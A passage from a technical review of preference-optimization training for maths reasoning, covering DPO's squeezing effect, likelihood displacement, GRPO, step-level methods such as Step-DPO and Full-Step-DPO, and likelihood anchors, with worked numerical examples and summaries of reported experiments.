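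A theorem in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which concerns models that use tools, points to the same kind of cause as the CHES score. Training against an incorrect response lowers the probability of a correct one more when the two have similar hidden vectors. The effect is also larger when the model already assigns the incorrect response a low probability, because the push against it is then stronger.

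In one maths experiment, a lower probability for correct solutions did not mean lower accuracy. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) applied several rounds of a version of DPO to models that solve problems over multiple turns. At the same point in the third round, the chosen solutions had an average log-probability of −166 without an added SFT term and −126 with one. The model trained without the term was therefore far less likely to reproduce the chosen solutions, but it was more accurate.

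## Where the lost probability goes and when accuracy falls with it

A model can become less likely to write the chosen solutions and still grow more accurate, as in that last experiment, if the lost probability goes to other correct solutions. Accuracy falls if it goes to wrong ones. The DPO loss doesn't determine where the probability goes, but because of the softmax function, pushing down an already unlikely output tends to raise the most likely one. This is called the squeezing effect.

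### One step against an unlikely answer

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 to four possible answers to a question, and only the answer at 0.30 is right. One training step then makes the answer at 0.01 less likely.

Write $z_i$ for the score of answer $i$, $p_i$ for its probability and $m$ for the punished answer. The gradient of the punished answer's log-probability is

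$$\frac{\partial\log p_m}{\partial z_i}=\mathbf{1}[i=m]-p_i,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=m]$ is 1 for the punished answer and 0 for the others. The term $-p_i$ comes from the softmax normaliser, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. A step against this gradient lowers the punished answer's score by $1-p_m$ and raises every other score by that answer's own probability. With a step of size one:

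| Answer | Change in score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, the model's favorite | +0.60 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| Right | +0.30 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Wrong | +0.09 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| Wrong, punished | −0.99 | 0.01 → 0.002 |

The right answer loses probability even though training punished only a wrong one. Lowering the punished answer's score by itself would have raised the right answer's probability slightly, from 0.300 to 0.302. The loss comes from the increases in the other scores, because the favorite's score increases the most. As in the three-answer example, an answer loses probability when its score rises by less than the probability-weighted average change. That average is 0.448 here, and the right answer's score rises by only 0.30.

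If the right answer had been the favorite, the same step would have raised it from 0.60 to 0.68. The effect also depends on which wrong answer training penalizes. A unit step against the wrong favorite, instead of against the answer at 0.01, would have raised the right answer from 0.30 to 0.44.

Yi Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, analyses this effect in a model whose hidden vector is fixed and whose output vectors can change. In this model, the punished output always loses probability, and the most likely of the other outputs always gains. The effect is usually stronger when the model is confident and when the punished output is unlikely. Part of the reason is that the push against an output grows as that output becomes less likely. It lowers the output's score by 0.40 when its probability is 0.60, and by 0.99 when its probability is 0.01. By contrast, the push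 in SFT weakens as the training example becomes more likely.

### Why the chosen response doesn't cancel the squeeze

DPO never pushes down a rejected response without also pushing up a chosen one. If both are single tokens that follow the same text, the two pushes change the score of token $i$ by

$$\big(\mathbf{1}[i=y^+]-p_i\big)+\big(p_i-\mathbf{1}[i=y^-]\big)=\mathbf{1}[i=y^+]-\mathbf{1}[i=y^-].$$

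The normalising terms cancel, which removes the squeeze. In the example, raising the right answer while lowering the answer with probability 0.01 increases the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.54.

With whole solutions, the normalising terms cancel only up to and including the first token that differs. In the two cookie solutions, that token is 24 in one and 12 in the other. After it, the two solutions no longer share the same preceding text, so the downward push on each later token of the rejected solution acts alone and keeps its normalising term.

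Those lone pushes happen in the rejected solution's text, but they can also affect the chosen solution because the same parameters produce both. Ren argues that the upward push on a chosen response is mostly local, while the squeeze from any one rejected response is weak but spreads widely. Across thousands of rejected responses, these weak effects can add up to more than the upward push. They also grow during training as the rejected responses become less likely.

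He tested the accumulation in a toy model that has a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicts each token from the one before. Training the model to raise the probability of random sequences flattened its predictions. Training it to raise the probability of some random sequences and lower that of others of the same length made its predictions more peaked, even though the sequences contained no pattern to learn.

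In language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, DPO on chat preferences lowered the probability of almost every kind of response that Ren tracked, including strings of random words. It raised the probability of one string, which Ren built by taking the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. This string shows where the model is concentrating its probability, but the model wouldn't write it as a response, because each token is predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the string's own earlier tokens.

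### Closing the gate on unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (May 2026) measures the effect in Pythia-410M, trained for five epochs on about 5,000 pairs of chat responses. Chosen responses lost 11.90 units of log-probability on average and rejected ones lost 26.35, while the most likely output gained 5.85. Unrelated text lost 27.55. The margin between chosen and rejected responses widened by 14.45, so training succeeded by the measure that DPO optimises.

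The proposed remedy is a gate that weakens the push against a rejected response once that response has become unlikely. Let $s$ be the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, and let $r^+$ and $r^-$ be the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The new loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-g\,r^-\,]\big),\qquad g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big).$$

The gate $g$ is almost exactly 1 when the typical token has probability 0.30, so the loss is then ordinary DPO. It falls to 0.5 when that probability is 0.10, and to 0.08 when it is 0.05. Training treats $g$ as a constant at each step, so the model can't lower its loss by changing $g$. The gate weakens the downward push, and it also reduces the margin used in the loss, so the upward push on the chosen response lasts longer.

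With the gate, chosen responses gained 1.17 units instead of losing 11.90. Rejected responses lost 7.31, and unrelated text lost only 1.42. The margin between chosen and rejected responses widened by 8.48, less than without the gate. A second version, which computes the gate from the rejected response's least likely tokens, gave similar results. Chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

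The size of the drop varied much more than the effect of the fix. Under plain DPO on the same chat data, chosen responses lost 6.24 units in Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size. The results varied even for Pythia-410M alone, where an appendix reports a drop of 4.84 instead of 11.90 for a run that it describes as having the same training budget.

The experiments also don't test accuracy. The only evidence of output quality comes from 30 chat prompts, for which two judge models chose the response closer in meaning to a reference answer. Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time. Both the gated and the ungated models often repeated a phrase over and over, so this compares weak models.

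Ren's own remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that neither would be unlikely when DPO started. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's responses 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. But when *Gradient-Gated DPO* repeated this method on Pythia-410M, chosen responses still lost 12.20 units, slightly more than under plain DPO. Both results may be right, since a judge's preference and the probability of the chosen responses are different measures.

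### Pairs written by other models

If the squeeze is strongest when the rejected response is already unlikely, off-policy pairs should be riskier. A rejected solution sampled from the model being trained starts out fairly likely, so DPO can lower its probability for some time before the squeeze becomes severe. A rejected solution written by another model may be unlikely enough to cause a severe squeeze from the first step.

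Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, reach the same prediction by another route. They attribute three properties to DPO:

- The probability of the rejected response drops drastically, much faster than that of the chosen response changes.
- Training degrades into suppressing rejected responses and loses its power to raise chosen ones.
- The probability that both lose disperses to responses outside the training pairs.

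The first two come from differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities, $\pi^+$ for the chosen response and $\pi^-$ for the rejected one:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^-}\bigg/\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial\pi^+}=-\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}.$$

If the preferred response has a probability of 0.30 and the rejected response 0.01, the loss changes 30 times as fast with the rejected response's probability as with the preferred one's. This ratio grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

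This overstates the imbalance. Training adjusts scores, not probabilities, and DPO pushes the two log-probabilities with equal strength. The ratio mostly reflects how much a small absolute change alters the log of a small number. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the gradients for individual tokens are of similar size. The upward push does fade, but the downward push fades with it because the same factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ multiplies both.

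Dispersion and squeezing are compatible, because the responses outside the training pairs include the model's most likely output. In the toy network, which has four prompts and ten responses, two responses never appear in a pair. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it as those two gained. The effect was mild when the chosen and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, which stood in for on-policy data, and worse when one or both started at 0.02.

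They then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on MATH problems. The chosen solutions came from the 33B model or the dataset, and the rejected ones came from the 33B model or a weaker Qwen model. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows the share of the 13B model's answers that were correct. SuperCLUE-Math is a second maths test, whose problems were not used in training.

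| Chosen from | Rejected from | Chosen log-probability per token | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | 12.2 → 14.4 | 58.8 → 64.6 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | 12.2 → 9.2 | 58.8 → 61.8 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | 12.2 → 12.8 | 58.8 → 57.0 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.09 | 12.2 → 9.3 | 58.8 → 52.9 |

Accuracy rose clearly on both tests only when Baichuan2 had written both the chosen and the rejected solutions, which supports the advice to train on-policy. The evidence that squeezing is the reason is weaker. Accuracy fell on SuperCLUE-Math when Qwen had written the rejected solutions, as we would expect from squeezing. But it fell on MATH when the chosen solutions came from the dataset, regardless of who had written the rejected ones.

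The 33B model's MATH accuracy didn't fall with any of the four kinds of pair. It started at 36.5% and ended between 36.6% and 38.1%. On SuperCLUE-Math, accuracy fell only when the chosen solutions came from the dataset and the rejected ones came from the model itself (on-policy), dropping from 84.4% to 79.0%.

Two features of the design make the comparison even harder to interpret. GPT-4 picked the best and worst of the Baichuan2 solutions and later graded the tests, so training on its picks may have taught the models to produce solutions that GPT-4 rates highly. The 33B model's solutions also weren't truly on-policy for the 13B model, which assigned them an average log-probability of −0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model itself.

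### Squeezing in reinforcement learning

GRPO also pushes down incorrect solutions, but it samples them from the model itself. In the example with four answers, the model produces its most likely wrong answer sixty times as often as the one with probability 0.01, so most of the downward push falls on the likely mistake. A unit step against wrong answers, averaged over the model's own samples, raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.38. Squeezing should therefore be a smaller danger than in off-policy DPO, though it can still happen when the model samples an unlikely wrong answer.

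Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that squeezing nevertheless limits GRPO by narrowing the range of solutions a model tries. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 3,000 questions and gave them 128 attempts at each of 150 competition problems, from five contests. The averages over the contests were:

| Model | Solved within 128 attempts | Accuracy per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before GRPO | 40.0% | 3.0% |
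| 1.5B after GRPO | 36.7% | 3.1% |
| 7B before GRPO | 34.7% | 2.4% |
| 7B after GRPO | 48.0% | 9.2% |

The smaller model (1.5B) solved fewer problems in four of the five contests, while the larger one solved more in all five. The smaller model solved only five fewer problems overall. Its score also dropped when Huo and colleagues trained it on 5,000 and 10,000 questions, although all three comparisons use the same starting score. They suggest that the smaller model began with a more peaked distribution, which GRPO then sharpened, but they didn't test this directly.

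The proposed remedy alternates GRPO with short rounds of imitation, in which the model trains on its own less likely solutions. The 1.5B model then solved 42.0% of problems within 128 attempts, while its accuracy per attempt stayed at 3.0%. The imitation may not have caused this result, because its learning rate was a thousand times smaller than GRPO's. The 7B model gained less, and it did slightly worse with the remedy than without it when trained on 5,000 questions.

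Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether we can learn much about a whole training run from the effect of a single step. They measured, at earlier checkpoints, whether the downward pushes had been moving the model towards the responses it gave at the end of training. In GRPO and PPO, these pushes mostly opposed the upward ones and had no stable direction of their own. Wang and colleagues think this helps keep the model exploring, which is nearly the opposite of what Huo and colleagues propose.

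In DPO, the downward pushes did not clearly move probability towards its eventual destination on prompts like those in training. On prompts from another dataset, they moved it away from that destination early in training and towards it later. This is consistent with the arithmetic of a single step, where a downward push can favor whichever output is most likely at that moment. The upward pushes change the model at the same time, so the downward pushes may not determine which output is most likely at the end.

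### From lost likelihood to lost accuracy

Displacement lowers accuracy only if correct solutions in the training pairs lose probability, that probability goes to solutions with wrong answers, and the change is large enough to alter what the model writes.

Correct solutions often lose probability under DPO, as the experiments on GSM8K and other maths problems showed, but not always. In Yan and colleagues' 13B model, the chosen solutions gained probability with three of the four kinds of preference pair.

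It is much less certain that the probability goes to wrong answers. A correct solution of 200 tokens might have a log-probability of −40, which is a chance of about one in 200 quadrillion, so making that one string even rarer has no noticeable effect on accuracy. The effect depends on whether the other correct solutions also become less likely. They may become more likely instead, which is the benign kind of displacement. Squeezing doesn't necessarily move probability to wrong answers either, because the model's favorite may be right. On problems that a model usually solves, concentrating probability on the favorite should raise accuracy, which may be part of why some models, such as Olmo 3 Think, improved under DPO.

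Whether the change affects the output depends on how it is spread across tokens. A fall of 11.9 log units makes a response about 150,000 times less likely, but spread evenly over 200 tokens it is only 0.06 per token, enough to lower a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.85. A model that always writes its most likely token would then produce the same text as before. Squeezing on its own also leaves the most likely token unchanged, since it gives that token the largest boost. But if the same 11.9-unit fall were all on the token 24 in the cookie problem, the model would almost never write the correct number.

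Small changes in probability can still lower accuracy when the model samples its tokens at random. If one hundredth of the displaced probability at each of the 200 positions went to an error that the model never corrected, about 10% of solutions would go wrong. The displacement would cause no wrong solutions if all of that probability went to harmless rewordings.

The 13B results show that the likelihood of chosen solutions can be a poor guide to accuracy. When Baichuan2 had written both solutions, the likelihood of the chosen ones fell by 0.05 per token, nearly as much as in the 200-token example, yet accuracy rose on both tests. When Baichuan2 had written neither, the likelihood of the chosen ones rose by 0.09 per token and accuracy fell on both tests.

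There is a mathematical reason to expect such mismatches. For a single problem, let $P$ be the total probability of all solutions that reach the right answer. Then

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{fin}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where the average is over correct solutions $y$ sampled from the model before training. (The ratio on the left equals the average of the probability ratios, and the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs.) If such solutions gain log-probability on average, accuracy on the problem has to rise. If they lose it, accuracy can go either way. For example, take two correct solutions with probability 0.25 each. If training moves one to 0.50 and the other to 0.0001, their average log-probability falls by 3.6, but the chance of a right answer is still 50%.

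Measuring $P$ on problems held out of training would settle the question. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many solutions to each problem before and after training and running a verifier on each solution. With 128 samples, the standard error for one problem is at most 4.4 percentage points, and averaging over many problems reduces it further. The samples would also show where the probability went. If squeezing is responsible, the most common wrong answer should become more common on problems that the model usually got wrong before training, and the right answer should become more common on problems that it usually got right.

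Huo and colleagues reported accuracy per attempt, which is close to this measurement. For the 1.5B model, it hardly changed, from 3.0% before GRPO to 3.1% after. But they sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which already favors likely tokens, and they didn't report how the probability of correct solutions changed during that training.

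## Correct steps inside a rejected solution

A wrong solution to a maths problem usually has some correct steps and may have only one bad one, but a correctness label covers the whole text. Working out which parts caused the wrong answer is a credit assignment problem, and DPO can't solve it for individual tokens. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that the loss scales every token's gradient by the same amount, whether or not that token contributed to the error.

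### One mistake in five steps

A shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and throws away 6 broken ones. It sells the rest in packs of 5 for 4 dollars a pack, then pays 20 dollars in rent. How much money is left? The only mistake in the rejected solution below is in step 3.

| Step | Chosen | Rejected | Net push on the rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 8 = 96 | 12 × 8 = 96 | none |
| 2 | 96 − 6 = 90 | 96 − 6 = 90 | none |
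| 3 | 90 ÷ 5 = 18 | 90 ÷ 5 = 16 | none up to the equals sign, then down on 16 |
| 4 | 18 × 4 = 72 | 16 × 4 = 64 | down, though 16 × 4 is 64 |
| 5 | 72 − 20 = 52 | 64 − 20 = 44 | down, though 64 − 20 is 44 |

As with the cookie solutions, the opposing pushes cancel until the two texts diverge, here after "90 ÷ 5 =". *TAB-PO* (2026) notes the drawback that the pair can't strengthen the shared steps either. If the model often gets 12 × 8 wrong, training on this pair won't correct that.

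DPO rightly lowers the probability of the 16, but it also lowers the probability of two valid calculations. Even the tokens "× 4", which appear in both solutions, can become less likely, because they follow 18 in one solution and 16 in the other.

Correct steps are penalized less than the table suggests, at least early in training. The push against a token equals one minus its probability, so it is weak while the token is likely. If the model gives 64 a probability of 0.99 after "16 × 4 =", the push against it is 0.01. If the model gives the mistaken 16 elsewhere in the solution a probability of 0.05, the push against it is 0.95. Correct arithmetic is usually predictable, so the push against it stays small until its probability starts to fall.

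Few real pairs share two whole steps, though, because solutions sampled separately often diverge within a few words. If the chosen solution had begun "Each box holds 8 pens", almost nothing would cancel, and DPO would also lower the probability of the correct steps 1 and 2.

Chosen solutions can have the opposite problem, where wrong steps are rewarded. Suppose a model writes 90 ÷ 5 = 16, then 16 × 4 = 72, then 72 − 20 = 52. The first two steps are wrong, but the mistakes cancel out, so the verifier accepts 52 and DPO makes both mistakes more likely. This is common on hard problems. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find errors in solutions, includes 500 solutions with right answers from each of two olympiad-level problem sets. Annotators found a wrong step in 32.2% of these solutions in one set and 51.8% in the other.

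### Training on the first wrong step

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reduces each preference pair to a single step. It keeps the DPO loss but adds the correct steps that precede the error to the prompt. The rejected response $s^-$ is the first wrong step, such as 90 ÷ 5 = 16, and the chosen response $s^+$ is a correct replacement, such as 90 ÷ 5 = 18. The loss excludes steps 4 and 5.

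Each pair starts from one of the model's own wrong solutions, which GPT-4 or a person reads until the first error. The model then writes several continuations from the last correct step. If a continuation reaches the right answer, its first step becomes $s^+$, unless a further check finds that the step got there by luck. Accuracy on MATH rose by 1.0 point for a 7B model when the model itself wrote the replacement step, but by only 0.3 when GPT-4 wrote it.

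With 5,000 pairs, plain DPO raised Qwen2-7B-SFT's accuracy on MATH from 54.8% to 55.0%, and Step-DPO raised it to 55.8%. For the 72B version, plain DPO raised accuracy from 61.7% to 62.5%, and Step-DPO to 64.1%. Step-DPO's lead over plain DPO at 7B is 40 problems out of 5,000, which could be chance, but its lead of 80 problems at 72B is more convincing.

Plain DPO did no harm here, but the same 7B model collapsed when Xu and colleagues trained it that way. Training on whole-solution labels penalizes correct steps in both experiments, so that penalty alone can't explain the collapse. The settings also differed. If each group used the same settings for its baseline as for its own method, Xu and colleagues trained for about eight times as many steps, with a $\beta$ of 0.05 instead of 0.4. At the lower $\beta$, a pair's margin $m$ must be eight times as large for the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$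 to shrink by the same amount.

Step-DPO's best-known result, a gain of nearly three points on MATH, comes from models with 70 billion parameters or more. The three 7B models in the original paper gained between 1.0 and 1.5 points. Reruns by others have found slightly less at this size. Xu and colleagues measured changes between −0.8 and +1.2 points on four models. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), from a group that overlaps with Xu's, found gains between 0.1 and 1.4 points on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with an average of 0.9. The average gain on GSM8K was 0.3. Neither rerun included a 70B model, so neither tested the larger gain.

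Both reruns also used GK2023, the Chinese entrance exam, but its scores are hard to rely on. Before preference training, Qwen2-7B-SFT scores 33.0% in one paper and 46.2% in the other on the same 385 problems, probably because the grading changed.

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning* also questions whether step 4 in the pens problem is blameless. After a model writes 90 ÷ 5 = 16, its best next step is to correct the mistake, and multiplying 16 by 4 takes it further from the right answer. Plain DPO discourages the multiplication but gives the model no example of a correction. The paper therefore adds a second training stage after Step-DPO, using pairs in which the chosen response flags and fixes the wrong step and the rejected one continues from it. The two stages together raised MATH accuracy by 1.1 points on average, only 0.2 more than Step-DPO alone.

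### A weight for every step

Having humans or GPT-4 label individual steps costs money. Xu and colleagues' method, Full-Step-DPO, replaces these labels with a step scorer. The scorer is a copy of Qwen2-7B-SFT with an added output for the score. To train it, they sample 32 solutions to each problem and label every step 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

These labels repeat the original problem, because the correct step 12 × 8 = 96 still gets a 0 in a wrong solution. But it also gets a 1 in every solution that reaches the right answer. If all 32 solutions start with 12 × 8 = 96 and 20 of them are right, the step's score should settle near 0.63. The score for the incorrect step 90 ÷ 5 = 16 should be close to zero, since it almost never leads to the right answer.

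The scores $r_i$ then set the weight of each step in the gradient. For a rejected solution, the weight of step $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}},$$

and for a chosen solution the minus signs become plus signs. Xu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5. If the five steps of the rejected pens solution score 0.63, 0.63, 0, 0 and 0, their weights are about 16%, 16%, 22%, 22% and 22%. The weighting is mild: scores lie between 0 and 1, so no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. It also doesn't spare steps 4 and 5. Their scores are low because the solution is already heading for a wrong answer, even though the calculations are valid.

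| Starting model | MATH: start | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO | GSM8K: start | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 54.9 | 55.4 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

Full-Step-DPO improved all eight scores, while plain DPO lowered six of them. Such a mild reweighting of steps seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The weights also sum to one within each solution, whereas plain DPO gives every step full weight, so a long rejected solution can outweigh a short chosen one. *ProcessBench* reports that wrong solutions usually have more steps. Removing this imbalance may help regardless of which steps get the most weight. Full-Step-DPO also uses the scorer to choose training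 pairs, taking the right solutions with the highest average scores and the wrong ones with the lowest.

Still, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a moderate $\gamma$ for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, which suggests that the step scores do contribute something. But *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on pseudo-labels, which stand in for real step annotations, did very badly at finding the first wrong step on ProcessBench.

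### Pairs at three levels

Another way to find the faulty step is to sample several continuations after each step and look for a rise in the share that fail, as *MDPO* (Lin, 2025) does. In the pens problem, perhaps 3 in 10 continuations fail after step 2 and all 10 fail after step 3 (90 ÷ 5 = 16), which identifies step 3 as the faulty one without a judge.

Multi-granularity DPO (MDPO) combines pairs of this kind with the usual pairs of whole solutions and with pairs that compare a miscalculated step to GPT-4's correction. Training on all three raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH from 54.2% to 56.5%, while plain DPO reached 54.6% and Step-DPO reached 55.1%.

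Lin also changed the loss, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of step-level blame. MDPO uses SimPO, which replaces the DPO log-ratios with the average log-probability per token and needs no reference model. On GSM8K, whole-solution pairs alone provided 0.8 points of the 1.7-point gain. Continuations from the faulty step added 0.7, and corrected calculations added 0.2.

The calculation pairs worked better on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers. Training on them alone raised the model's accuracy from 42.1% to 45.5%, while plain DPO reached only 42.6%. But Lin had made some of the training problems by substituting harder numbers, much as GSM-HARD does, so the model may have improved because it had practiced on similar problems.

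*GPO* (2025) also starts from selected points within a solution, which it calls critical steps. It beat plain DPO in all seven reported comparisons, by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

### Braking before shared tokens suffer

Other methods keep the labels unchanged and try to limit how much training lowers the probability of correct steps in rejected solutions. In *Future Policy Aware Preference Learning for Mathematical Reasoning*, Oh et al. (2025) note that correct and incorrect solutions share many useful tokens, such as equations and symbols. DPO's updates shrink as the margin between the preferred and rejected solutions widens, but Oh et al. argue that by then DPO may already have lowered the probability of these tokens too much.

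Their method, FPA, decides how hard to push by looking at a forecast of the model instead of the model as it is. Let $z_\theta$ be the current token scores and $z_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model's. The forecast is

$$\hat\pi=\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\lambda)\,z_\theta-\lambda\,z_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the forecast extends every change since the start of training by half. Suppose the margin is 20 and $\beta$ is 0.1. DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is then 0.12. If the forecast margin is 30, the factor drops to 0.05 and training on that pair nearly stops. In DPO this factor scales the updates for the chosen and rejected solutions equally, so it doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

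Adding FPA to plain DPO raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points across three models and two tests, with an average gain of 1.2. The largest gain, 5.75 points, came from one model on MATH500 with a different loss, SimPER. SimPER has separate factors for the chosen and rejected solutions, so FPA can weaken the push against the rejected one while hardly changing the push towards the chosen one. Applying the forecast only to the rejected solution's factor worked about as well as applying it to both. FPA also prevented a collapse that occurred with SimPER alone after about 25,000 training steps, when the probabilities of both solutions fell sharply.

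Oh and colleagues tested whether a lower learning rate would have the same effect as FPA. With SimPER, the lower learning rate scored 66.9% on MATH500, against 72.8% for FPA. They conclude that lowering the learning rate brings no benefit in general, but this doesn't match their DPO results on MATH500, where the lower learning rate scored 66.8% and FPA 66.5%. On GSM8K, FPA was ahead by 1.3 points.

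Even without FPA, DPO raised the average score in this experiment from 55.5% to 61.1%, using only labels for whole solutions. FPA added another 1.2 points, about a fifth of DPO's gain.

*GAW-PO* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual tokens. It gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1 and lowers the weight if it estimates that penalising the token would interfere with preferred behaviour. A method like this could in principle spare the "× 4" in the pens problem while still penalising the 16.

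### Which differences teach reasoning

All of this work on blame assumes that a model learns from a pair mainly through the difference between a right solution and a wrong one. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Decomposing the Delta* by training Nemotron-8B, an Nvidia reasoning model, on four sets of pairs drawn from the same 3,500 maths problems. The sets covered all four combinations of a right or wrong chosen solution with a right or wrong rejected one.

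The model started at about 71.1% on a group of maths tests, and every set raised its score, even the one that preferred wrong solutions to right ones. Right over wrong did best, at 73.0%, and wrong over wrong did worst, at 71.9%. On science and other technical questions, the two sets whose rejected solutions were wrong scored about half a point higher than the two whose rejected solutions were right.

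Lee and colleagues infer that much of what the model learns comes from the quality of the reasoning, independent of the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the result from the backwards set, where the chosen solutions presumably also contained worse reasoning. Some of the gain may come from an effect common to all four sets, such as a change in the length or format of the model's solutions.

A second experiment gives better evidence about reasoning quality. The experiment used 16,500 pairs in which a 32B model wrote the chosen solution and a 3B model the rejected one, much like the pairs behind Olmo 3 Think. A judge model rated each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including accurate calculation and step coherence, meaning whether each step follows from the one before. Training then used only the pairs with the widest gap in one quality. Choosing pairs by step coherence gave the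 most consistent results, and 5,000 selected pairs did about as well as the full set. That may partly reflect diminishing returns, since 5,000 random pairs might also have come close.

The pens solution would not rank high by this measure, because its steps follow from one another and only a division is wrong. If step coherence matters most, a pair with one isolated error is less useful for training than a pair whose rejected solution is incoherent, even though the isolated error is much easier to identify. An incoherent solution may have no single first mistake for Step-DPO to correct.

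## Keeping up the likelihood of correct solutions

A likelihood anchor is a term or constraint, added to the preference loss, that stops the probability of the chosen response from falling. Step-level methods instead change which parts of a rejected solution the loss penalizes. Researchers can also use anchors to test the displacement explanation, because adding one can leave the pairs and labels unchanged. If accuracy recovers when the chosen solutions stop losing probability, displacement was probably part of the problem.

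### An anchor in the three-answer example

In the three-answer example, half a unit of movement in DPO's direction, (0, 1), lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.41. The simplest anchor adds some SFT on the chosen response. This pushes the hidden vector along the gradient of the right answer's log-probability, which is (0.4, −0.1). Adding twice that gradient to DPO's direction gives (0.8, 0.8), and half of this takes the hidden vector from (0.969, 0.511) to (1.369, 0.911):

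| Answer | Before | After DPO | After DPO with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (chosen) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Wrong (rejected) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Wrong (not in the pair) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

The right answer now gains probability, and the margin still widens, by 0.40 instead of 0.50. The wrong answer outside the pair hardly benefits.

An anchor can be too weak or too strong. Suppose a training step pushes the chosen response up with strength $a$ and the rejected one down with strength $b$, so the parameters move along $a\,g^+-b\,g^-$. If the two gradients overlap, a small step raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one only when

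$$\frac{\langle g^+,g^-\rangle}{\|g^+\|^2}\;<\;\frac{a}{b}\;<\;\frac{\|g^-\|^2}{\langle g^+,g^-\rangle}.$$

In the example, these limits are 1.6 and 5.1. Plain DPO always has a ratio of 1, which is too low here, and the anchor in the table raises it to 3. Above 5.1, the rejected answer would also start to gain probability. The limits are exact only for very small steps. At a ratio of 2, half a unit of movement would leave the right answer at 0.49, slightly below where it started, although this ratio is within the limits.

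### How the main anchors work

Most anchors change this ratio in one way or another. As before, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* adds an SFT term, averaged over the tokens of the chosen solution:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-r^-]\big)\;-\;\frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

With the paper's settings for GSM8K, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this anchor is weak at first and has most of its effect late in training. For a 200-token solution, the upward push on the chosen solution starts at 1.1 times the downward push on the rejected one. The ratio reaches 1.4 when the margin is 20 and 8.5 when the margin is 50, because DPO's pushes fade and the SFT push doesn't.

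DPO-Positive, which dates from 2024, uses a penalty that applies only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-r^--\lambda\max(0,-r^+)\,]\big).$$

While $r^+$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Once $r^+$ turns negative, the ratio jumps to $1+\lambda$. In the earlier example, the correct solution's log-probability fell by 10 and the incorrect one's by 30, which greatly lowered the DPO loss. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, the same change raises the DPO-Positive loss from 0.69 to 3.05, so training would reverse it.

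Another option is to weaken the push against the rejected response. DPO-Shift, from Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r^+-f\,r^-]\big).$$

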